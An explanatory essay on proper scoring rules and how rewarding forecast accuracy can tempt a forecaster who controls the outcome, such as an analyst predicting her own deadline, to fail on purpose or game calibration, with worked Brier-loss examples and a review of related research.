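# Perverse incentives when a forecaster also controls the outcome

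## How forecasts are scored, and the assumption that the forecaster cannot affect the result

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a reward or a penalty. Meteorologists use such rules to check weather forecasts, and prediction platforms use them to grade their members. Most of the theory concerns events the forecaster cannot affect, like tomorrow's weather. But people also forecast their own deadlines, firms forecast their own earnings, and traders sometimes bet on events they could bring about. In those cases, rewarding accuracy also gives forecasters an incentive to make their forecasts come true.

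An analyst has to write a document for a client. On Monday she tells her manager that she has a 70% chance of finishing it by Friday, and the manager will score her on that figure. In the theory of scoring, the probability she states is called the *report* (r, here 0.7). The outcome is 1 if she finishes by Friday and 0 if she doesn't. The manager, who asked for the forecast and cares whether the document arrives, is the principal. The success probability, q, is the chance that she finishes, given what she then does during the week. If she thinks q is 0.7, she may say 0.7, or she may say 0.9 because it sounds better. Scoring rules exist largely to penalize that kind of exaggeration.

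### Grading a stated probability

The best-known score for a yes-or-no event is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the analyst reports a 0.7 probability of meeting her deadline, her loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if she meets it and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if she misses it. Lower is better, and the loss ranges from 0 for a forecaster who is certain and right to 1 for one who is certain and wrong.

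The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters who know how they will be graded start "playing the system", because it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect their score than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". His version adds the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the loss used here. For ten actual rain forecasts, he calculated a score of 0.19, which is 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale.

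The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The analyst who says 0.7 gets ln 0.7, about −0.36, if she finishes and ln 0.3, about −1.20, if she does not. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confidently wrong. If the analyst had said 0.99 and not finished, her Brier loss would be 0.98 and her logarithmic score −4.6. If she had said 0.999, her Brier loss would barely change, but her logarithmic score would fall to −6.9. With a forecast of exactly 1, it would be minus infinity.

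Calibration, unlike these scores, is a property of many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, if the analyst gives a 70% chance of meeting each of twenty deadlines and meets fourteen, those forecasts are calibrated. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had said 80% or more, so he advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

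A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, though. It rained on three of Brier's ten occasions, so someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten, but their Brier loss would have been 0.21, more than double the 0.095 of the actual forecasts. Their forecasts would have lacked sharpness. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses "sharpness" to mean how concentrated the forecasts are. The Brier loss depends on both calibration and sharpness.

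### Why honesty pays under a proper rule

*Scoring Rules*, a teaching chapter by Zhang and Ding, starts with a score that needs no squares or logarithms, in which the forecaster gets as many points as the probability she put on what happened. If she says there is a 90% chance of snow, she gets 0.9 points if it snows and 0.1 if it doesn't. This score rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance of snow is 60% expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points if she says so, but 0.6 points if she claims to be certain of snow. Her expected score is a straight line in the probability she reports, so her best report is always 0 or 1, unless she thinks the chances are exactly even.

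The Brier loss replaces the straight line with a curve whose lowest point is in the right place. With probability q the analyst finishes and loses (1 − r)²; with probability 1 − q she misses and loses r². Her expected loss is therefore

L(r) = q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r².

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to r is −2q(1 − r) + 2(1 − q)r, which simplifies to 2(r − q). This is negative when r is below q and positive when r is above q, so the best report is r = q. The expected loss is then q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q², which simplifies to q(1 − q).

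Multiplying out the brackets gives a more useful way to write the same thing:

L(r) = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The second term is the price of misreporting, and it is just the squared distance between what she says and what she believes. The first term is what remains even if she is perfectly honest, because the event is uncertain. (If she doesn't know q exactly, her best estimate of it takes its place, and the argument goes through unchanged.)

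For an analyst whose true chance is 0.7, the three rules give these expected results:

| Report | Points equal to stated probability (higher is better) | Brier loss (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

Under the Brier and logarithmic rules the honest report wins, while under the naive rule she should claim certainty.

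A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who cannot affect the event expects to do at least as well by reporting her belief as by reporting anything else. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier and logarithmic rules are strictly proper, as are infinitely many others. Zhang and Ding derive these two using calculus. If f(x) is the payment when the forecaster gave probability x to the outcome that occurred, and q is the probability she believes, honesty can only be optimal if q times the slope of f at q equals 1 − q times its slope at 1 − q. Slopes of 1 − x and 1/x both satisfy this condition, and yield the Brier and logarithmic rules respectively.

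Gneiting and Raftery prove more generally that a rule is strictly proper exactly when it arises from a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) curve, which plots an honest forecaster's expected score against the true probability q. For the Brier rule, with the loss turned into a reward, the curve is −q(1 − q). It is lowest at even odds, where an honest forecaster expects to lose 0.25, and rises to zero at both ends, where she is certain of the outcome.

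The general idea of proper scoring rules has been traced back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and the word "proper" apparently to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers turned these rules into a systematic method during the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology, and Leonard Savage built a theory of subjective probability on them.

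Even when nobody controls the event, the scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the forecaster's sole aim is the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that the theory typically assumes risk neutrality, meaning that she cares about the average payment and not how much it varies. A cautious forecaster paid according to her Brier loss might move her report towards 0.5, where the payment is the same whatever happens.

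### The step that holds q fixed

The derivation above varied r and held q fixed. This is correct for rain, because saying 0.9 instead of 0.7 does not change the weather. The term q(1 − q) comes from uncertainty that the forecaster's report cannot affect, so all she can do is bring the other term, (r − q)², to zero by reporting honestly.

It is less clear that q is fixed for the analyst, because she can work late on Thursday or go home early, and q differs between the two cases. If she reports honestly, her expected loss is 0.21 at q = 0.7, but only 0.09 at either q = 0.9 or q = 0.1. A reward for accuracy can therefore in principle favour deliberate failure (bringing about the worse outcome because it improves the forecast's score). The definition of a proper rule does not exclude this, because properness compares different reports about the same q and does not address which q she ought to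 bring about.

Early work on scoring rules explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot affect the result. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, cite a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy, which lists among its assumptions that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. They add that most later work makes the same assumption without mentioning it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also says that the literature on honest prediction largely depends on this assumption. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, state it as the condition under which proper scoring rules reward accurate reports.

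In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalls that his earlier paper was about how to pay a weatherman, first so that he would state his real probabilities and then so that he would run the experiments his client would have wanted. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. This led McCarthy to conjecture more generally that when the outcome of a business depends entirely on a contractor, the only way to make him try as hard as the owner would is to sell him the business. He offers no theorem, writing that "it's all programmatic". Unlike the weatherman, whose experiments could only improve his knowledge of the weather, the contractor can change the result.

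### Control, announcement, interest and knowledge

People often call a forecaster "not independent" of the event, but the phrase covers at least four situations that affect the derivation differently.

The simplest way for the assumption to fail is for the forecaster to act on the event directly. The analyst is one example. In *Company Stock And Bond Ratings*, the statistician Briggs gives another, a hypothetical man who forecasts rain in Tucson for the next day and also owns a cloud-seeding company. He can forecast rain and then seed the clouds to produce it, so q depends on what he does after making the forecast.

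The assumption can fail even if the forecaster only announces a forecast. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a traffic forecast. Drivers hear that a road will be busy and take another route, so the road is clear. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses the example of inflation, where a prediction of high inflation leads people to buy before prices rise, and their buying pushes prices up. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. Chan's paper starts from the usual yes-or-no model, in which the event has one true probability whatever the expert says, and replaces that probability with a function of the forecast. In the terms used above, q now depends on r, so we can no longer hold q constant when differentiating.

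A forecaster who benefits from what other people believe poses a different problem from one who can affect the outcome. Suppose an umbrella seller thinks the chance of rain is 40% but tells passers-by that it is 80%. His words don't affect the weather, so q doesn't change. If he is scored by Brier loss, exaggerating raises his expected loss by (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16. He will still exaggerate if the extra umbrella sales matter more to him than that increase. This violates the assumption that he cares only about his score, but not the assumption that he can't affect the result.

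Economists have long studied this sort of motive, which can arise even when the forecaster has no power over the event. *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer* (Green) models an informed person who reports to someone else, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Because the two want different things, the report may not be accurate. The interest can also be professional. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) compares forecasters who compete in a contest with forecasters who care about their reputation, and finds that contestants spread their forecasts too far apart when the winner takes everything.

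Inside knowledge is what people most easily mistake for control, but the theory still holds when a forecaster has it. A colleague at the next desk, for example, might see how the analyst's draft is coming along but have no hand in it. If the draft looks good in half of all weeks, when q is 0.9, and bad in the other half, when q is 0.5, then the manager, who can't tell which sort of week it is, does best to report 0.7 every time, with an expected loss of 0.21. The colleague reports 0.9 or 0.5 as appropriate, with expected losses of 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. A principal who wants good forecasts wants the better-informed person to score better. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) restates this as a general property of strictly proper rules. If two forecasters both make the best use of what they know, the one with additional information gets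 the better expected score. One may object to inside knowledge on other grounds, such as fairness to the other forecasters, but it gives nobody a reason to misreport.

In practice, a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. A market researcher who predicts poor sales for a new product may persuade the firm not to launch it, and then nobody finds out what the sales would have been. Because the forecast can change what happens, the firm has an interest in what the researcher says. *The Forecaster's Dilemma* calls such forecasts influential and concludes that the pressure on the researcher to bias the figure grows with the forecast's influence, while forecasts without influence generally create no such pressure.

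The analyst may be in all four situations at once. She can decide how hard to work, and if she says 40% on Monday, the manager may send someone to help her. Either changes q and so violates the assumption. She also wants him to think she is reliable, which may tempt her to misstate q but does not change it. She knows the state of her draft better than he does, which only helps her estimate q. On Friday, the manager's record will contain her forecast, 0.7, and the outcome, 1 or 0. He cannot tell from those two numbers which of these influences affected them.

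## Failing on purpose in order to be right

Suppose the analyst no longer cares whether the client gets the document and wants only to minimize her Brier loss. If she reports honestly, her expected loss is q(1 − q). She can reduce this only by making the outcome more certain, and it doesn't matter to her score whether that outcome is delivery or failure.

Suppose her best effort gives her a 0.8 chance of finishing by Friday. If she reports 0.8 and works as hard as she can, her expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If she reports 0 on Monday and does no work, her loss is zero. She also hasn't lied, since her forecast was correct.

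Being better at the job reduces the temptation to idle but doesn't remove it. An analyst with a 0.95 chance of finishing expects to lose 0.0475 by trying, and one with a 0.99 chance expects to lose about 0.01, while idling loses nothing. Only someone who is sure to finish does as well by working as by idling.

Predicting failure is the safer way to be right because failure is usually easier to guarantee than success. If the document needs five separate things to go right, and each has a 96% chance, all five go right only about 82% of the time. She can miss the deadline by making just one of them go wrong. A commenter in *Using Prediction Book (or other prediction software) for motivation*, an online discussion about a website where people record their predictions, wrote that the easy way to perfect accuracy about your own actions is "to predict failure, and then fail intentionally". Nobody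 in the discussion reports having done it.

Failing on purpose is not always the analyst's best option. If the manager has quietly asked a colleague to finish the document should she fail to, doing nothing might still leave a 0.3 chance of success. Her expected penalty would then be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if she idles and 0.16 if she works, so she is better off working. In general, she compares the lowest and highest success probabilities she can reach and picks whichever is closer to certainty (0 or 1).

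Switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't remove the incentive to push the outcome towards certainty. The curve of expected scores behind every such rule is strictly convex, so it is always highest at one end of whatever range the forecaster can reach. A rule with a flat curve would remove the incentive, but it wouldn't be strictly proper, and it would give essentially the same score whatever the forecaster said and whatever happened. A comment under *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests this possibility. Convexity is also useful because it rewards forecasters for learning more, which is why the colleague at the next desk, who had seen the draft, expected a better score than the manager. But the rule also rewards the idle analyst, who reduces her uncertainty by doing nothing.

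*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the incentive towards certainty changes what a worker does, even though she also cares about other things. She must state the probability that she will take a photograph in the daytime rather than at night. She expects sun with probability 0.7, cloud with 0.2 and rain with 0.1. A daytime photograph is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 in cloud and 0 in rain, while a night photograph is worth 0, 5 and 8. If she can earn at most 5 for accuracy, her best plan is to say 90% daytime and go out at night if it rains. If she can earn 10, her best plan is to say 100% daytime and go out in the daytime even if it rains. This loses her 8 when it rains, or 0.8 on average, but raises her expected reward for accuracy by about 0.94. Oka and colleagues prove that only strictly proper scoring rules guarantee that the worker's best forecast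 matches her conduct. Her forecast is honest under both plans, but under the second she achieves the match by changing her conduct.

### Once the report is on record

So far the analyst has chosen her report and her effort together. But people often give an honest forecast first and think about the score later, when they can no longer change the forecast.

With r fixed, failing instead of succeeding changes her loss by

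r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1.

| Report | Loss if she finishes | Loss if she misses | Change from missing (2r − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

Reporting a probability of success below one half gives her an incentive to fail, and reporting one above it gives her an incentive to succeed. She gains nothing by aiming for an intermediate probability of success, q, because for a fixed report r her expected loss is r² + q(1 − 2r), which is linear in q. If she reported 0.3, she does best by making q as low as possible, even though 0.3 was her honest estimate.

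This is awkward for anyone who takes on hard work and is candid about the odds. Suppose the analyst honestly says 0.3 on Monday, and on Wednesday the client drops half of the requirements, raising her chance of finishing to 0.9 if she tries. Her expected loss is 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45 if she tries to finish, but only 0.09 if she lets the deadline pass. Under the logarithmic score, the incentive also switches at a forecast of one half, and an unexpected success after a very low forecast brings an especially large loss because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

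A high report, by contrast, works like a small bonus for finishing. The person who started the PredictionBook discussion hoped to use this and asked whether optimistic predictions could make people more productive. That person had tried it on two related tasks and found that it "did not work at all". Another user had recorded a fair number of such predictions without noticing much effect, and thought the method might help someone who strongly wanted to be well calibrated. Two people's impressions are little evidence of how common the effect is, but they suggest that a score can be a weak motive when no money depends on it.

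In theory, a large enough reward for accuracy should lead people to act as they earlier forecast. Oka and colleagues simulated forecasters who faced a situation they hadn't planned for, in which the value of each possible action was redrawn at random. As the maximum reward for accuracy rose, the simulated forecasters more often chose one of the actions they had earlier called possible, even though another action might have been worth more to them.

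### Seven tasks out of ten

Calibration is easier to game than the Brier loss, because the forecaster doesn't need to be certain of any outcome. Suppose the analyst has ten tasks and gives each a 70% chance of getting done. If she finishes exactly seven, she looks perfectly calibrated. She can work through the list in order and stop as soon as the seventh is done.

If each task has a true 80% chance of success when she tries, she will end on exactly seven about 88% of the time. An honest colleague who tries at ten independent tasks, each with a true 70% chance of success, will end on exactly seven only about 27% of the time, because the total varies by chance. Over a single batch of ten, the manipulated record will usually look better than the honest one.

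The Brier loss, by contrast, favors finishing more tasks. With seven tasks done out of ten, her average loss is 0.21, and each further task she finishes cuts the loss on that task from 0.49 to 0.09. If she finished all ten, her average loss would be 0.09, but her calibration would look poor because everything she called 70% likely would have happened. A manager who looks only at calibration therefore rewards her for abandoning three tasks that she might well have finished.

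She can fail on purpose if she is heading for too many successes, but she can't always make up for too few, so it helps to forecast a lower success rate. If she rates the same ten tasks at 50% and stops after five successes, her forecast matches the result more than 99% of the time.

*One's Future Behavior as a Domain of Calibration*, a post by someone who forecasts a weekly list of tasks, describes an even simpler check: comparing the sum of the week's probabilities with the number of tasks done. Someone who wanted to impress others could pass it by finishing tasks, quickest first, until the number done matched the sum. The post's writer wants to plan better and so has no reason to do this, but an employee whose bonus depended on the check would have one.

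### What the argument assumes, and where it fails

The argument for deliberate failure depends on several assumptions. The forecaster cares only about her score on this one forecast and chooses her effort accordingly. She can make failure certain or nearly certain without any loss to herself, but she can't do the same for success. Someone else has set the task, and it counts towards her score whatever the result. Finally, the scoring rule rewards correct forecasts of failure and success equally, as the Brier loss does.

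People often drop tasks for good reasons. The weekly forecaster once planned to sign up for a library membership, found that it cost more than expected, and gave up the idea. The record looks just like deliberate failure, since it shows a forecast and then a task left undone, but the forecaster dropped the plan because of the price and not to improve the score. The score may well have been a reason to sign up anyway. If the forecast had been 0.9, dropping the plan would have meant a loss of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

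The writer usually leaves such cases out of the evaluation. This is sensible for private use, but it gives up the assumption that every task counts, and a forecaster who cared only about her score could exploit that. She could report a probability of 1 for every task, finish what she could, and declare the rest no longer worth doing, which would bring her measured loss to zero. A manager who wants to allow for good reasons for dropping a task would have to judge those reasons himself, or have the analyst announce that she is dropping the task before she knows how it is going.

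A harder case is someone who gives a task a 20% chance, feels discouraged by the number, and never starts. She hasn't chosen to fail for the sake of her score, so the assumption that she sets her effort with the score in mind seems false. One test is whether she would have slackened just as much if nobody had been keeping score, though even she may not know. The weekly forecaster warns that people who value calibration over acting well might "deceive" themselves into skipping whatever they rated as unlikely. This forecaster cares more about getting things done than about a good calibration score, and so doesn't feel seriously affected, but still hides the forecasts until the week is over. Hiding them should weaken both the discouragement and the 2r − 1 incentive, since both depend on remembering the number, but it does nothing about a forecaster who planned to fail before writing the number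 down.

Psychologists have studied whether expectations can hold performance down even without a scoring rule. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people are uncomfortable when what they do conflicts with what they believe. In *Performance expectancy as a determinant of actual performance*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1962) tested the theory's prediction that people would rather confirm their expectations of themselves, and the experiment supported it. Schlappe (1970), in a master's thesis, examined whether participants' need for approval and cues about what the experimenter wanted might explain the result. If Aronson and Carlsmith's interpretation is right, some people who do badly after a low forecast are protecting their view of themselves and have no interest in the score.

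If nobody else sets the analyst's tasks, she can get a low loss without failing, by choosing easy ones. If she fills her week with jobs she is 99% sure to finish, she expects to lose about 0.01 on each. Forecasters can also choose easy questions about events they don't control. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that someone with an average Brier loss of 0.16 who wants to lower it should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Any forecast between 40% and 60% will worsen her average whatever happens. One remedy the paper proposes is to make everyone forecast every question, which works for questions about elections. For an analyst forecasting her own work, this means that her manager sets the tasks. She can then no longer pick easy ones, but she can still fail at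 hard ones on purpose.

Missing the deadline may also earn the analyst a reprimand. If she minds that, she cares about something besides her score, and what she does depends on how much she cares. But even if she cares only about scores, failing on purpose can be a mistake if she has made other forecasts. Suppose she has also put a 90% chance on the client renewing its contract, and the true chance is 90% if the document arrives on time and 20% if it doesn't. Her expected loss on the renewal forecast is then 0.09 if the document is on time and 0.65 if it is late. If she tries to meet the deadline, her expected loss is 0.16 on the deadline forecast plus about 0.20 on the renewal forecast, or 0.36 in all. If she fails deliberately, it is zero on the deadline forecast and 0.65 on the renewal forecast, so she does better by trying.

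### What forecasting platforms do about it

Researchers have recognised for some time that rewarding forecasts can reward bad behaviour. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give the example of an in-house market on a product release that encourages sabotage. Public platforms have paid more attention to other problems. Sempere and Lawsen's catalogue covers forecasters who copy the crowd, withhold information or gamble on a top place, but not forecasters who bring about the outcome themselves. They mention that different forecasts about Ebola could lead to different numbers of deaths, but in that case the harm comes from how other people respond to the forecast.

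Their paper does show that some people care about points instead of accuracy. A forecaster in the top 1% on the platform CSET-Foretell commented, on a question about a US antitrust suit against big technology firms, that a yes would earn him a lot of points, while a no would probably come only in five years, when he would no longer care. He couldn't make the government sue anyone, so he could only distort the forecast. Sempere and Lawsen also argue that such incentives can affect results even if nobody consciously follows them, because the people who happen to act in line with them rise in the rankings. By the same reasoning, a firm that promoted staff on the Brier loss of their own deadlines might end up run by people who predict that they will deliver nothing and then deliver nothing.

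The June 2025 competition rules of Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, exclude employees of the site and its partners, along with their immediate families and households. This keeps out some people who might be able to influence a question, such as the staff of a sponsor whose product the question concerns. The site's etiquette guidelines also ask members to disclose a conflict of interest when they argue about how a question should resolve, for instance by saying how many points they stand to win. The competition rules let the site remove anyone it believes has cheated, but they have no specific provision for entrants who can bring about the event they forecast. An engineer at an unconnected company could still forecast that her own product will ship late and then delay it, unless Metaculus found out and decided that this was cheating.

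## How an agent weighs accuracy against the outcome

The analyst who predicts failure and then does no work cares only about her score. Most people who forecast their own work also want it to succeed, and they find it tiring. Whether they would fail on purpose depends on how much they care about the score compared with the result and the effort.

Suppose that finishing the document is worth V = 10 to the analyst and that the effort of trying lowers her payoff by c = 4. She has a q = 0.8 chance of finishing if she tries and no chance if she doesn't. Without a score, trying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4 to her and idling is worth nothing, so she tries. The accuracy weight, w, is how much one unit of Brier loss lowers her payoff, in the same units as V. At w = 10, being certain and wrong would lower her payoff as much as losing the document's full value.

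### When failing is worth it

An honest report leaves her with an expected loss of q(1 − q), which costs her w times that amount. If she plans her report and her effort together, she tries only if

qV − c > w·q(1 − q).

The left side is 4 and the right side is 0.16w, so she tries if w is below 25. Above 25, she reports 0 and lets the deadline pass.

A weight of 25 is large, because it means she cares two and a half times as much about the gap between a perfect forecast and the worst possible one as about the document. But the threshold is much lower for a job that is barely worth doing. If she valued avoiding the effort at 7.5, trying would be worth only 0.5 to her without a score, and a weight just above 3 would be enough to make her fail on purpose.

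Someone with no net stake in the job has a threshold of zero. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies such a worker, who doesn't care whether he works hard or slacks unless the score gives him a reason to. His manager predicts how long the task will take. In one example, a badly chosen pair of scores lets both the manager and the worker gain if the manager predicts a late finish and the worker slows down to match it.

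The analyst might also make her forecast on Monday and only decide on Thursday whether to work. With the report r on record, finishing instead of failing lowers her loss by 2r − 1, and trying raises her chance of finishing by q. Trying is therefore better than idling by

qV − c + w·q(2r − 1).

If she has said 0, her gain from working instead of idling is 4 − 0.8w, which is positive when w is below 5. At those weights she can't carry out a plan to say 0 and idle, because on Thursday she would rather have the document. If she has said 0.8, the gain is 4 + 0.48w, which is positive at every weight.

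A plan is self-consistent if its report is honest and the agent still wants to carry out the rest of the plan once the report is on record. The table compares the two plans at four weights.

| Accuracy weight w | Value of "say 0.8, then try" | Value of "say 0, then idle" | What she would do after saying 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.68 | 0 | Try |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0 | Idle |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0 | Idle |
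| 30 | −0.80 | 0 | Idle |

When w is below 5, only trying is self-consistent. Between 5 and 25, both plans are, and she prefers to say 0.8 and try. But she can still end up idling by accident. If w is 10 and she says 0.1 on Monday because she is gloomy, she will do better by idling on Thursday, as she would after any report below 0.25. She then gives up a plan that was worth 2.40 to her. As w rises, this tipping point moves up from 0 towards one half, the tipping point for someone who cares only about the score.

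When w is above 25, she prefers to fail, but reporting 0.8 and trying is still self-consistent. At w = 30, she fails only because she can choose her report. If her manager reported 0.8 for her and scored her on it, she would still try.

A high report can also keep her working too long. Suppose she has said 0.8, w is 10, and on Wednesday she finds that the remaining work will take 9 units of effort instead of 4. The document is no longer worth the effort, since 0.8 × 10 − 9 = −1. But trying also reduces her expected Brier penalty by 4.8, so she carries on.

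### Letting effort vary

The analyst so far either tries or doesn't. In practice she can work a bit more or a bit less, and each further gain in the chance of finishing usually costs more than the last. A simple way to model this is to let her choose q directly at a cost of kq²/2, where k measures how hard the job is. If her report is honest, she gets

qV − kq²/2 − w·q(1 − q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives V − kq − w(1 − 2q) = 0, and so

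q = (V − w)/(k − 2w).

This is her best choice if k > 2w and the answer lies between 0 and 1. Without a score, w is 0 and she chooses q = V/k.

When k = 10 and w = 1, if the document is worth 6 to her, she chooses 0.6 without a score and 5/8 = 0.625 with one. If it is worth 4, she chooses 0.4 without a score and 3/8 = 0.375 with one. If it is worth 5, she chooses 0.5 either way.

The same score makes one analyst work harder and another work less because q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5. An analyst starting from 0.6 makes the result more predictable by working a little harder, while one starting from 0.4 does so by working a little less. Rearranging the formula shows that scoring multiplies the distance between q and one half by k/(k − 2w), which is 1.25 here. The turning point is at one half because the Brier loss is symmetric between success and failure.

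At w = 1 she gives up only about 0.003 in the value of the work, net of effort, and saves about 0.006 in Brier penalty. But the multiplier grows quickly as w rises. At w = 2 the analyst who values the document at 6 chooses a success probability of 0.67, and the one who values it at 4 chooses 0.33. At w = 4 they choose 1 and 0, so two people who would otherwise have finished 60% and 40% of such documents now finish all and none of them, respectively, and both have perfect scores. Once w reaches k/2, intermediate effort is never best, and she picks whichever extreme is worth more to her.

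The analyst with V = 6 and w = 1 can reach the forecast of 0.625 by repeated adjustment, without solving the equation. Suppose she first reports 0.6, the chance of finishing she would choose if her forecast weren't scored. With that report on record, the score gives her a small bonus for finishing, so she chooses q = 0.62. If she notices this and reports 0.62 next time, she will choose 0.624, then 0.6248, and so on towards 0.625. Each forecast is slightly too low until her behavior stops changing.

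### An honest forecast of changed conduct

Oka and colleagues, whose worker had to predict when she would take a photograph, generalize this argument. Their worker must take exactly one of several actions tomorrow. Before she acts, an outside event such as the weather puts her in one of several scenarios, whose probabilities she knows. Each action has a value to her in each scenario. Today she declares a probability for each action. Tomorrow she sees the scenario, acts, and receives the value of her action plus a reward that depends on her declaration and her action.

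Oka and colleagues describe someone who collects photographs from a crowd of workers and wants to know when a worker will arrive so that he can plan. They do not assume that he prefers one time to another. The analyst's manager, by contrast, wants the document, not just accurate notice that it won't arrive.

Oka and colleagues prove that if the reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, the worker's best declaration is always self-fulfilling, meaning that it matches her conduct and that she has no wish to depart from her plan once she sees the scenario. First suppose that her best plan involved a declaration that didn't match her conduct. She could keep her conduct and change the declaration to match it. Her actions would be worth the same, but her expected reward would rise, by the definition of strict properness, so the original plan wasn't the best one. Next suppose that on a rainy day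 she would rather do something other than what she had planned. She could have put that change into the plan from the start and kept the same declaration. That would have raised her expected total, so again the original plan wasn't the best one.

Oka and colleagues also prove the converse, that only a strictly proper rule works for every possible worker. If a rule isn't strictly proper, then for some set of probabilities a false declaration is rewarded at least as well as the true one. They imagine a worker who has exactly those probabilities. She has one action for each scenario, and each action is enormously valuable in its own scenario and worthless in any other. No reward for forecasting can change which action she takes, but she loses nothing by making the false declaration.

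The proof shows that her declaration will match her conduct, but not that the reward leaves her conduct unchanged. In the photography example, Oka and colleagues use the spherical rule, which is also strictly proper. It divides the probability she gave to the action she took by the square root of the sum of all her squared probabilities, then multiplies the result by the maximum reward. The table shows three of her plans, each with its honest declaration.

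| Plan | Declared chance of daytime | Average value of the photographs | Total at maximum reward 5 | Total at maximum reward 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime in sun, coin toss in cloud, night in rain | 80% | 8.8 | 12.92 | 17.05 |
| Daytime unless it rains | 90% | 8.8 | 13.33 | 17.86 |
| Always daytime | 100% | 8.0 | 13.00 | 18.00 |

At a maximum reward of 5, the reward changes her choice only when it is cloudy. Both times are then worth the same to her, and the reward breaks the tie in favor of daytime, which is already the more likely choice. She switches to going out in the daytime whatever the weather at a maximum reward of about 8.5, where her average loss from ignoring the rain equals her gain from a more certain forecast.

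This worker also has a range in which two plans are self-consistent, as the analyst does between 5 and 25. If she has declared 100%, she will go out in the rain whenever the maximum reward is above 8. If she has declared 90%, she will wait until night on rainy days as long as the maximum reward is below about 9.1. Between 8 and 9.1, she will do whichever she has declared. At 10, a declaration of 90% would be false, because she would go out in the daytime even if it rained.

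Oka and colleagues show that if rewards for forecasting range from zero to some maximum, the analyst will never give up more than that maximum in the value of her action, because no reward could make up for a larger loss. On a rainy day in the example, she gives up 8 to earn 10. The bound is reassuring when the rewards are small compared with the value of the work, but it covers only the analyst's own loss. A manager might lose far more from a late document than the analyst could ever gain in score.

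Finding the best plan can be hard, since eight actions and eight scenarios allow over 16 million plans. Oka and colleagues prove that the worker never gains by choosing between actions at random, but she still has all those plans to compare. As a shortcut, they suggest starting with any declaration, working out the best action in each scenario, changing the declaration to match, and repeating until nothing changes. This process always stops at a self-fulfilling declaration, but not necessarily the best one. For example, an analyst with w = 10 who started from a report of 0 would stop immediately, and would keep predicting failure and failing.

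They tested the shortcut on simulated workers, with values drawn at random between 0 and 100 and maximum rewards of 25, 50 and 100. It took about two rounds on average and always reached at least 92% of the best achievable total. In those simulations it started from the plan that would be best without any reward, which helps it avoid poor endpoints like the analyst's.

In their simulations of workers who met situations they hadn't planned for, larger rewards also led the workers to name fewer possible actions beforehand. Workers who used the shortcut named more actions than those who had found the best plan, so they stuck to their declarations more often. The experiments involved no people, so they show how the model behaves, not how often a real worker would go out in the rain.

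The theorem applies only when the forecast affects the result solely through the worker's own choices. She has no reason to misstate those choices, because she makes them to serve the same ends as her forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues find that when announcing the forecast itself changes the result, for instance because other people react to it, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not honest.

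### Caution, foresight and self-control

The forecaster in this model is risk neutral, but a cautious analyst may behave quite differently. At w = 10, reporting 0.8 and trying gives her 5.6 if she finishes and −10.4 if she doesn't. The average is 2.40, but she may prefer the certain zero from reporting 0 and idling. She might also try but report less than 0.8, because a lower report reduces her loss if she misses the deadline, which is her worst case. Strict properness therefore doesn't guarantee an honest report from a risk-averse forecaster, and if she lowers her report too far, she may decide not to try.

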